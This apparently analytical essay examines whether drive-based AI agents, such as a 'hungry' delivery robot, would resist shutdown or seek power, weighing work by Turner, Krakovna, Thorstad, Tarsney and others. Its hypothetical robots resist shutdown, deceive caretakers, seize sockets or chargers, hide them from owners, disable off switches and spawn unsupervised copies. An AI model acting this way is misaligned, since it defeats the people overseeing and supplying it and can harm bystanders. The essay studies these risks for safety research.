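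The chess program is weak evidence, because its model of the world contains pieces and squares but no power switch. It couldn't plan to stay on even if staying on would help it win. Boudry and Friederich themselves write in *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection among AI systems, that a chess program has no information about what it is or how it affects the world, and that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that have this information.

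Boudry gave a better example in a discussion with readers of the Human Progress newsletter. He said an intelligent drone ordered to find a target and blow itself up could act skilfully without wanting to survive. One reader answered that the drone must still preserve itself until it reaches the target. Boudry replied that it wouldn't care if someone overruled the order and switched it off. This is true if the designers made obeying new orders part of its goal, but an order to hit the target doesn't produce that obedience by itself.

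Boudry also proposes a rule that sets the AI's reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. Suppose the delivery robot expects 100 points from tomorrow's work. It gets none of them if it accepts shutdown tonight or if it resists and the rule takes effect, so it loses nothing by resisting. If it has a 10 per cent chance of escaping the rule, resisting is worth 10 points on average. To deter the robot, the designers would have to subtract more than about 11 points whenever they caught it, or more than about 1,100 if it expected 10,000 points from its future work.

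Limited goals would help more than this rule, but LeCun's agent doesn't have them. Its intrinsic cost applies during and between tasks, so it is the kind of persistent goal that Boudry advises against. His essay therefore gives a reason not to build LeCun's agent, and little assurance that the agent would be safe.

Boudry quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's joke that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors. In a footnote, Boudry adds that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others interfere with their life goals. Byrnes's argument requires only those two traits.

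### When selection could make machines selfish

Boudry accepts that machines would want to survive and dominate if they evolved as animals did. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that this kind of evolution is already beginning. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that the differences affect how many copies they leave, and that copies resemble the originals. AI systems in a competitive market meet these conditions, and Hendrycks expects the most selfish ones to spread.

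Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have made many breeds gentle and obedient. People likewise decide which AI systems to copy, release and replace. Market competition needn't change this, since customers and regulators can favour safe products. For example, airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer.

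Breeders don't always want gentleness, and Boudry and Friederich warn that an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeders can also select for a trait by accident. Suppose a firm copies the robots that deliver the most parcels, and some of them succeed by blocking the charger so that rivals run out of power. The firm would then be unintentionally breeding robots that take control of chargers.

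Boudry and Friederich consider a similar worry, that developers don't understand the systems they are selecting. They answer that farmers bred crops long before anyone understood genes, and that such ignorance doesn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. Their answer is convincing for faults that people notice and dislike, such as poison in a potato, but less convincing for the robots at the charger, whose bad behaviour improves the score the firm looks at.

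A selfish AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting AIs. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but hunger could provide the initial selfishness. A robot that expected people to leave it uncharged if they discovered its plans would have a reason to hide them, even if it were the first of its kind.

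Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. If such systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. But Boudry and Friederich think very intelligent systems would design their successors rather than leave them to chance. They deliberately set aside Russell's kind of argument, so their paper can't show that machines without such a history would be safe.

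### Whether a machine can want anything

A more radical objection is that today's machines don't want anything, so it makes no sense to worry about what they want. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* draws on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. He works in the enactive approach, which goes back to the neuroscientist Francisco Varela and explains thinking by the way living things keep themselves going. A cell must constantly rebuild its own parts, including its membrane, or it falls apart, so some things are good or bad for it. Nothing a language model writes affects whether the model holds together, so on this view it has nothing to care about.

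Di Paolo thinks an artificial body could also be capable of caring, as biological life is, if its parts depended on one another and on surroundings that might stop supporting them. He imagines a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise, but may overheat when it practises. Such a robot would care about its existence first and its tasks second, and might refuse to go to Mars. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, whereas in the enactive approach survival has to be the main goal from the start.

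LeCun's hungry robot would probably fail Di Paolo's test, because it stops when its battery runs out and can start again unharmed when someone plugs it in. Its hunger is only a number, but its planner works by comparing numbers, so the robot would take the spare card whether or not it cared in Di Paolo's sense. If engineers did build a machine that passed the test, his view implies that it would put its own survival ahead of its owner's instructions.

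Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a more practical objection in the same essay. She argued that someone you send for coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. She is right that intelligent agents don't always pursue a goal at the expense of everything else. But fetching coffee takes a few minutes, and the person fetching it cares about other things. Over longer periods, people do try to gain control over their circumstances. They save money, and some buy a house so that no landlord can make them leave. They do this for security, and most have no wish to dominate anyone.

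## Whether having a goal of any kind makes power worth seeking

Everyday examples, such as saving money and fetching coffee, can't show how often having a goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. A mathematical result could be more general, and Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to provide one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021). The paper cites Zador and LeCun's Scientific American article as one source of the opposing view. Its theorem is about whether an agent that wants something gains from having power, and it doesn't assume that the agent has any drive to dominate.

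### A theorem about most reward functions

Turner and colleagues model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Every state has a reward. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward, and they use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents. Instead of choosing particular rewards, they ask which actions would be optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

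Suppose the delivery robot stands in a lobby with two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to a corridor with one room, and the right door leads to a corridor with three. Once the robot enters a room, it stays there. If each room's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the right door is optimal in three cases out of four.

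This assumes that the robot looks far ahead. With a discount factor of 0, it would compare only the two corridors, and each door would be the better choice half the time. As the discount factor approaches 1, the long stay in the room outweighs the moment in the corridor, and the proportion of cases in which the right-hand door is better approaches three quarters.

Power, in the paper, is how well the agent could do from its present state, averaged over a range of reward functions:

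POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the discounted reward the best policy would collect from state s under one reward function, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Subtracting R(s) leaves out reward the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the left corridor has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

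The theorem requires a symmetry between the two choices. We must be able to relabel the states so that everything the agent could do after one choice has a counterpart after the other. In the example, we can swap the two corridors, and the left room with any room on the right. Every route behind the left door then matches one behind the right door, leaving two routes on the right unmatched. The robot must also have no other way into the rooms. Turner and colleagues prove that under these conditions the choice with more routes is optimal for most reward functions, and leads to more power for most distributions of rewards. They acknowledge that irregular chance events can break the symmetry. For example, the left door might lead to a lift that stops at a random floor, while the right door leads to nothing similar.

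"Most" here means most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the rooms. For example, rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be arranged in 24 ways. The 10 is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever the rewards, the side with more routes is the better choice in at least as many arrangements as the other side. This count gives every arrangement equal weight, although they note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

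They apply the result to shutdown by treating "off" as a state the agent cannot leave. If the agent maximises its average reward over the long run and can reach several other states where it could stay, most reward functions favour one of those states. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends in a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of final states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

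This is a good answer to the claim that only an evolved instinct could make a machine avoid being switched off, but a weaker answer to the claim that machines won't take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove this. They also write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

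### Where the hungry robot goes

If the building's only charger is in the left room and the robot's only goal is to have a charged battery, it will take the left door every time.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the hungry robot is among the quarter of cases where the left door is best. But it shows that the theorem implies little about a robot whose drive we know. The 18 arrangements that favour the right door describe robots with other drives, such as one that wants to be in a stationery cupboard as much as this one wants to be at the charger. If someone moved the charger to the right, the hungry robot would go right, but the number of rooms there still wouldn't affect its choice.

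Even the paper's measure of power changes once we know the drive. If the charger is certain to have a reward of 1 and everything else 0, the left corridor has a power of 1 and the right corridor 0. Turner and colleagues point out that the measure depends on the distribution of rewards. A distribution that rewards only shutdown gives the shutdown state the most power.

So the theorem can't settle whether hunger gives an agent a reason to seek control. It is most useful to someone who knows how an agent's surroundings work but has no idea what the agent wants. Byrnes instead starts with a specific drive and asks what would satisfy it.

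### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, as input. The procedure is retargetable from left to right if, whenever a setting sends the agent left, swapping entries in that setting would send it right.

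When the best room is on the left, swapping its reward with that of any of the three rooms on the right makes a robot that picks the best room go right instead. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if n such swaps always work and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings send the agent right as left. The three swaps here give the example's ratio of three to one. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the settings would send the agent right.

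The result applies even to very simple decision procedures. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples chooses an outcome at random, and a robot that chose among the four rooms this way would also go right three times out of four. That robot tends to end up with more options although it doesn't want anything, so a tendency to keep options open is not enough to show that an agent values them.

A procedure that always makes the same choice is not retargetable, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because people want agents that they can direct to many tasks. LeCun's configurator fits this prediction, since it adjusts the agent to each new task. Hunger fits it less well, because he wants its definition to stay fixed. If hunger outweighs everything else, the robot will stay at the charger whatever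 task it is given.

### Goals that fit the training

Designers don't choose reward functions at random, and training rules out many goals that an agent might otherwise have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the result still holds under these conditions. They consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end, much like the example of the chargers and the green lamps.

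Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a situation it never met in training, where one action shuts it down. Training has not constrained the rewards of unfamiliar states, so swapping rewards between those states produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent can reach n places it could keep returning to, and its discount factor is high enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. That minimum is three quarters for three such places and 90 per cent for nine.

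The paper explicitly assumes that the agent learns a goal and that each compatible goal is equally likely. It also assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite, that no reward is negative, and that the new situation is so different that the agent can't get back to any state it knew from training.

Two of these assumptions fit hunger badly. If engineers train the delivery robot in an office and then move it permanently to a warehouse, every state there is new, and the theorem assumes that training hasn't settled the reward of any of them. But a drive responds to a feature of a state, such as the reading on the battery gauge. A robot that disliked a low reading in the office will probably dislike one in the warehouse too. Krakovna and Kramar similarly start by describing a goal as internal representations of favoured and disfavoured features. They then simplify this to a separate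 reward for each state, which allows rewards to be swapped between states in ways that wouldn't fit a robot with a drive.

The ban on negative rewards matters because LeCun's agent minimises discomfort, which amounts to negative reward. Suppose the off state and three warehouse rooms cause discomforts of 1, 2, 5 and 10 in some order. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, an agent experiences the off state only once, while staying in a room counts 20 times at a discount factor of 0.95. Staying in any room therefore causes at least 20 units of discomfort, and being switched off causes at most 10. The robot would choose shutdown in all 24 arrangements, the reverse of the theorem's result.

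In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, an agent that is shut down stays in the off state forever and collects that state's reward at every step, so subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's best choice, even if all the rewards become negative. Whether a hungry or hurting robot would resist shutdown therefore depends on the score its designers give to being off and on whether the robot receives that score once or repeatedly, and neither theorem can determine these.

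### Thorstad's case against the theorems

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that these results give little support to fears of an AI takeover because they prove the wrong thing. An agent that avoids shutdown or keeps its options open needn't try to disempower humanity. It may even gain power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, by shutting itself down, if it values being off.

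Thorstad developed this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). Power may help with many goals even if agents are unlikely to pursue it, and agents may pursue some power but not enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

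Byrnes would agree about Thorstad and the bank, but he argues that an agent with only hunger, pain and curiosity would lack the other values that hold Thorstad back. Byrnes's 2023 claim is also more modest than the one Thorstad attacks. A robot that deceives its caretaker to get a card has gained some control over a person, but it hasn't disempowered humanity. Thorstad's objection is strongest against anyone who infers a global catastrophe directly from the theorems.

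#### Counting arrangements

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by counting permuted rewards, because an agent acts on the values it has. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime. That doesn't mean a decent person was lucky to avoid becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make the person more likely to commit one.

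Defenders of the theorems could reply that an AI's values might be much less secure than a decent person's, because its designers can't reliably inspect or specify them. That may be true, but it is a claim about training that counting arrangements doesn't establish.

The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either agents would go there, which gives engineers an easy way to make them safe, or sophisticated agents would notice that its states are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

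The same thing can happen in the building with two doors. If chalk lines divide the floor of the left room into ten squares, and each square counts as a separate place to stay, there are ten places on the left and three on the right. The left door is then optimal for ten thirteenths of the arrangements, although the building is otherwise unchanged. One could reply that hardly any realistic goal distinguishes between the squares, whereas many distinguish between being on and being off. This is sensible, but it replaces the count with a judgement about which goals are realistic, as Thorstad says one must.

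#### Clever agents with simple goals

Thorstad's 2024 paper raises an objection he calls the wise fool problem. The theorems concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but model them as having simple rewards and no grasp of the reasons against doing so. He notes that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. In the 2026 paper, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research, and it refused, giving moral reasons.

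One answer to a question is weak evidence of what a model would do when acting on its own. The objection is also weaker against LeCun's agent, which would be designed to make sophisticated plans in pursuit of simple motives. Such an agent could understand why people object to losing the card and, like Byrnes's observer of the ice-cream queue, use that knowledge only to get what it already wanted. Thorstad accepts that an agent might understand morality without being moved by it, but he thinks that people who fear this must give an argument for it.

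#### The older theorem about resources

The 2024 paper also examines a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which is closer to Byrnes's argument because it doesn't rely on shuffled rewards. In the model, an agent moves resources between regions of the world and values each region separately. If it is indifferent to a region, it prefers to strip that region of resources whenever that lets it gain more elsewhere. If it cares about the region, but by no more than an amount c, it will still interfere when the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

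Thorstad finds the part about indifference plausible but unsurprising. His example is that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Designers could also make the agent value the region where people live, and nothing in the model is a reason to think they would give that region a low weight.

But for an agent with a single drive, we don't have to guess the weight. A hunger term scores the robot's own battery and gives no value to the office, where people need electricity for their computers. If diverting the office's electricity would keep the battery full, and nothing else deters the robot, it has a reason to do so. So the older theorem fits Byrnes's case better than the newer ones do, although it adds little to what he had already argued in words.

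### Why options often can't be ranked by power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the general claim, and has tried to state it without assuming discounted rewards. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) represents a situation as a branching tree of choices and chance events, in which each path ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. An agent's plan gives each outcome a probability, and these probabilities together are called a lottery. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

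His agents maximise expected utility, which is the average of how much they value each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. He treats their utilities as random and assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of utilities is impossible, and that an agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

"Wider" can mean several things. In the simplest case, one situation offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more. Suppose the robot could have the spare card and still ask the caretaker for a charge. It would lose nothing by having the card, and some robots would gain. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose a situation of this kind. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk to get it.

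An agent can rarely gain options without losing others. If taking the card would offend the caretaker, the robot loses the option of being on good terms with him, and neither situation contains all the lotteries of the other. Tarsney therefore also compares situations after relabelling their outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. He finds that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with the wider range after relabelling as it is to choose the other. It is strictly more likely to do so if the other situation's relabelled range lies inside the wider range without touching its edge.

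Many pairs of situations still can't be ranked, and he proves that no complete ranking by power could predict the choices of random agents. The proof compares two kinds of influence, a veto and a boost. Applied to the four rooms, a veto lets a robot rule out one room, leaving it an equal chance of ending up in each of the other three. A boost lets a robot pick one room, giving it a 1/2 chance of ending up there and a 1/6 chance of ending up in each of the others.

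| What the robot values | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooms worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One room worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A robot prefers the veto if it is easy to please and the boost if it is hard to please. We can't say which influence a random robot would choose, or which is the greater power, without knowing which kind of robot is more common.

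Drives can supply the missing information. A robot that wants only to avoid a flooded room has the values in the top row, and a hungry robot that wants only to reach the charger has those in the bottom row. So pain and hunger can make different kinds of influence attractive, even in the same building. This is a problem for a general theory of power-seeking, but not for predicting what a particular drive will do.

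### When nearly everything is within reach

Tarsney finds that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. An agent with absolute power can get whatever it likes best, so no alternative could give it a higher expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. With this much power, the agent can have both vetoes and boosts, so the difficulty of comparing them largely disappears.

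Not every agent should try to get such power. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. A robot that expects 0.99 without trying should try only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent, but a robot that expects 0.2 should try if its chance is above 20 per cent. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents that already have very good prospects or would lose a lot by trying. He thinks the theory may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world where many of them hold one another in check, as people do now.

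An agent can also have power over outcomes without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when people want different things and won't defer. Two robots with a charger each can both have secure supplies, but if they share one charger and both insist on using it tonight, one can be sure of a charge only if the other can't prevent it.

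### What a theorem about drives would have to assume

A theorem about hunger would need to hold the hunger term fixed and vary only the agent's other rewards. In the two-door example, suppose task rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 are assigned to the four rooms in every order, and the room with the charger, which is on the left, gets a fixed bonus. Without the bonus, 6 of the 24 arrangements favour the left door. A bonus of 6 raises this to 12, a bonus of 9 to 18, and a bonus of 11 to all 24. The result depends on how strong the drive is compared with the robot's other rewards, which an argument about most reward functions cannot determine.

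The model would also need people in it. In the two-door example, nobody can withhold electricity, so going to the charger involves no control over anyone. The earlier choice between relying on the caretaker and taking the spare card does involve a person. Let ε be the chance that he fails on a given night, D the discomfort of a flat night and k the effort of taking the card. If the card guarantees a charge every night from then on, the robot does better to take it when

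εD/(1 − γ) > k

With the earlier figures of 5 per cent, 100 units and 20 units, this is true for any discount factor above 0.75. If the caretaker fails only one night in a thousand, the discount factor must be above 0.995. Within this model, the result is exact for every robot with this hunger term, whatever its other rewards are, provided that the card does not affect those rewards.

That proviso excludes most of what LeCun and Zador rely on, including punishment, rival machines and a built-in respect for people. A theorem that covered those would need a penalty for resisting people, a probability of getting caught, a weight for each competing motive, and the agent's score for being switched off. In the case of hunger, the inequality also treats every failure to charge as equally bad, although missing one night would barely affect a robot with a nearly full battery.

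## Hunger: whether a need that can be satisfied still leads to hoarding and control

Hunger seems likely to cause less trouble than an open-ended goal, such as delivering as many parcels as possible, because a robot can have enough charge. Hunger may still cause trouble, since a full battery tonight doesn't guarantee a full one tomorrow, and a robot that looks ahead may care about both.

### A reward for getting closer to enough

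Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the mathematics of a hunger that can be satisfied. They built on Hull's theory to explain how animals learn to keep their bodies stable. Their drive D combines the distances of all the body's variables from their set points:

D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

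As with the delivery robot's battery, the reward is the drop in drive, D now − D next. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and both larger than 1, so that a deep shortage is disproportionately bad. For example, with n = 4 and m = 2, a battery twice as far below its set point produces four times the drive.

An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can. To see why, let D₀ be the drive now, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

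(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every later drive appears twice, once as a loss when the agent arrives at it and once as a gain, one step later, when the agent leaves it. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise its total reward only by lowering the discounted sum of its future deviations in the second bracket.

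The result depends on discounting. If γ is 1, the second term disappears for any path that ends at the set point, and every such path earns the same total reward. A robot could then spend a year with an empty battery and lose no reward, as long as someone eventually charged it. With any discount factor below 1, the robot earns the most reward by recovering quickly and staying recovered.

Overshooting the set point reduces reward, so such an agent has no reason to overeat. However, Keramati and Gutkin model people who overeat very tasty food by adding a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on hunger. When the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and each portion adds K to the body's reserves, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K. A robot with a set point of 80 per cent, charges of 10 points and a docking bonus of 100 would behave as if its set point were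 85, so it would overcharge, but only up to a limit.

### Hunger that hasn't happened yet

Because the sum includes future deviations, the agent has a reason to act before it is hungry. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment on rats that received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response. The theory also predicts that animals can learn deliberate precautions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold.

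Some precautions make things worse at first. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a homeostatic agent will accept a larger deviation now if that reduces the total deviation later, much as a body runs a fever to clear an infection. A robot that uses some of its charge to secure its supply would be making the same kind of trade-off.

Whether a satisfied agent has a continuing reason to hoard or seek control depends on what happens when it rests. In the original framework, an agent that does nothing stays where it is, so a satisfied agent could remain satisfied forever. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, consider this unrealistic and let the agent's reserves run down by themselves. Batteries also run down by themselves, so a robot can't satisfy its hunger permanently.

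### What a socket is worth

Suppose a household robot's owner forgets to recharge it on 5 per cent of days, and each missed charge causes it 1 unit of discomfort. At a one-time loss of 2 units, the robot could secure its own wall socket and never miss a charge again. By the formula used for the spare card, the socket would save it 0.05/(1 − γ) units. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the saving is 0.5 units, so the robot leaves the socket alone. At 0.99 the saving is 5 units, so the robot takes it. The two options are equal at 0.975. At that discount factor, discomfort a month away still counts for a little under half as much as discomfort today, so the robot doesn't need extraordinary foresight to want the socket.

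This calculation fits LeCun's agent, whose intrinsic cost measures discomfort itself. Keramati and Gutkin instead base reward on changes in the drive. Their robot loses 1 unit of reward when it misses a charge and regains it when the owner plugs it in the next day. Its net loss comes only from the delay and equals 1 − γ, or 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. Over the robot's whole future, the socket is therefore worth only 0.05 units of reward, whatever the discount factor.

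Whether 0.05 is enough depends on how the work of getting the socket affects the robot's reward. If the work drains its battery and makes it 2 units hungrier for a day, that also lowers its total reward by only 2(1 − γ), and the break-even point is still γ = 0.975. But if the designers subtract 2 points of reward for the effort separately, the socket will never be worth getting.

Designers do add separate penalties of this kind. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to forage for two types of food. They multiplied the drop in drive by 100 and subtracted small penalties for bad posture and for the force the robot's motors used. If hunger were the only reward, the factor of 100 would not change the robot's choices. In the socket example with a separate penalty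 of 2, the same factor would raise the socket's value from 0.05 to 5, more than the penalty, so the robot would take it.

#### The risk of getting caught

Suppose the owner may catch the robot in the act and switch it off for good. If the designers score being off as a permanently flat battery, getting caught costs 1 unit every day from then on. With a probability q of getting caught, the socket is worth taking only if

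(0.05 − q)/(1 − γ) > 2

A 1 per cent risk raises the break-even discount factor from 0.975 to 0.98. A risk of 5 per cent or more deters the robot however patient it is, because it would be trading a separate 5 per cent chance of a flat battery each day for at least a 5 per cent chance that its battery will be flat every day.

A small continuing risk deters more than a larger risk that soon ends. Suppose the owner doesn't watch the installation but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of noticing the socket afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss from discovery is about 9 units, compared with a saving of 5. No other discount factor makes installing the socket worthwhile either, because more patience increases the weight of both the saving and the eventual shutdown.

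The threat fails if the designers score the off state as zero discomfort, because getting caught would then end the robot's hunger as effectively as the socket would. Even when the threat works, it gives the robot something else to control. If the robot can reduce the risk with little effort by hiding the socket or disabling the off switch, it has a reason to do that first, as Russell's coffee robot did.

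### Stores outside the body

A homeostatic agent can hoard energy without consuming more than it needs. A robot's set point limits how much charge it tries to keep in its battery, but not how many charged packs it keeps in a cupboard, because the battery gauge doesn't measure those packs.

How much the robot hoards depends on how its supply fails. If the owner's lapses are independent and one spare pack covers one missed day, a robot with one spare goes flat only when the owner forgets twice in a row, so its daily chance of going flat falls from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first pack saves about 4.75 units, the second about 0.24 and the third about 0.01. If each pack takes 0.1 units of effort to obtain, the robot stops after collecting two, whereas a robot maximising its number of packs would keep collecting.

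Real interruptions often last longer. An owner who goes on holiday for a month misses thirty charges in a row, and a robot that foresees this could use thirty packs. The shape of the drive makes long shortages disproportionately bad, which gives the robot more reason to prepare. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent learned to prefer the steadier of two compartments that supplied the same amount of energy on average.

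A stockpile can't protect the robot from an owner who decides to get rid of it. The robot would need influence over that decision, or a supply the owner can't cut off. So a limited appetite leads to limited hoarding when the danger is that the owner forgets to supply it, but it can still give the robot a reason to control a person who might cut off its supply permanently. Even then, the robot has no use for a second supply if the first can't fail.

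All of this assumes an agent that can predict the owner's behaviour. Many homeostatic agents built so far learn by trial and error, without a model of the world. Such an agent would have to discover the benefit of a private socket by chance before it could learn to want one.

### Several needs at once

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that an agent with several bounded needs would be safer than one that maximises a single quantity. He suggests giving each need a target and penalising the squared distance from it:

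score = −w₁(x₁ − x₁\*)² − w₂(x₂ − x₂\*)² − …

Here x is the level of something the agent needs, x\* is its target, and w is its weight. Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones, so the agent attends to whichever need it has neglected most. Eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. An agent that pursued one need to an extreme would also have less time for the others. Once every need is close to its target, the agent has little left to gain and can rest.

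Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction. If its designers build it on the assumption that its targets may change, it has little reason to plan far ahead, and when all its needs are met, it has no strong incentive to resist a new task. He proposes that the agent should also need to "be agreeable" and to avoid harming its operators.

The argument is convincing that an agent with targets, unlike a battery maximiser, has no reason to turn the world into batteries for their own sake. It is less convincing about the means of meeting those targets. Suppose the household robot also needs cooling and spare parts, its owner neglects each of the three needs on 5 per cent of days, and the discomforts add up. A master key that secured all three supplies would reduce the robot's discounted discomfort by 0.15/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the key, like the socket, is worth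 taking when it saves more than 2 units, the robot should take it at any discount factor above 0.925, compared with 0.975 for the socket. Having more needs leaves the robot less time to pursue any one of them, but it also increases the value of things that help meet them all, such as keys and money.

How the needs combine also matters. Suppose one need is to be agreeable, and the robot is 2 units short of its target. Under Pihlakas's formula, with a weight of 1, making up the shortfall is worth 4 points however hungry the robot is. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, with n = 4 and m = 2, it is also worth 4 points if the battery is full, but only about half a point if the battery is 4 units below its set point. Keramati and Gutkin chose this feature to match animals, in which hunger suppresses other motives such as sex. They don't claim that their theory covers social rewards, but an engineer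 who copied the formula could build a robot that becomes less considerate as it gets hungrier.

Pihlakas acknowledges that instrumental objectives such as accumulating money or "building guarantees against future risks" may have no natural limit, but he thinks diminishing returns and competition from the agent's other needs would keep them in check. He also warns that a need the agent can never meet could take up all its attention, because it would always be the furthest from its target. The agent would have to be able to give up on it. He says work remains to be done on getting agents to accept new targets without manipulating anyone.

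### Ever greater certainty

A bounded goal may still leave an agent with unlimited work, because the agent can always become more certain that it has met the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that has made exactly a million paperclips can't be completely sure it counted correctly, so it may keep checking.

A reader raised a version of this in a comment on Pihlakas's post. The reader imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also lazy, so that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant to it. The AI wouldn't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness. The copy would then work to raise the probability of success from 99.99 to 99.9999 per cent, with almost no effort from the original. The reader argued that giving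 the AI other needs wouldn't prevent this, because it could attend to them while the copy built the fortress.

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and said he was proposing bounded needs as one requirement for safety, without claiming they would be enough. He disputed that making the copy would have no downside, since the original would be responsible for whatever the copy did. He added that somebody presumably wants the 100 paperclips and will take them away, so nobody needs to guard the bin forever. That is reasonable for paperclips but not for hunger, because a robot will keep needing electricity however much it receives. The point about responsibility helps only if the robot itself counts the harm its copy does as a downside.

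In the socket example, with a discount factor of 0.99, reducing missed charges from 5 per cent of days to 0.5 per cent gains the robot 4.5 units. The next tenfold reduction gains 0.45, and the one after that 0.045. Eliminating missed charges entirely would gain it no more than 5 units. A robot that has to do the work itself will therefore stop early, while it still misses some charges.

But those 5 units limit only the robot's own effort, so it could still do great harm to other people. If a copy, or a very capable robot, could cut the power to the rest of the street for 0.01 units of its own effort, a saving of 0.045 units would be enough reason to do it. The objection is therefore strong against an agent that has powerful means, can use them with little effort, and has no concern for anyone else. It is weak against a robot that has to work hard to build up a stockpile, for example by carrying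 battery packs upstairs itself.

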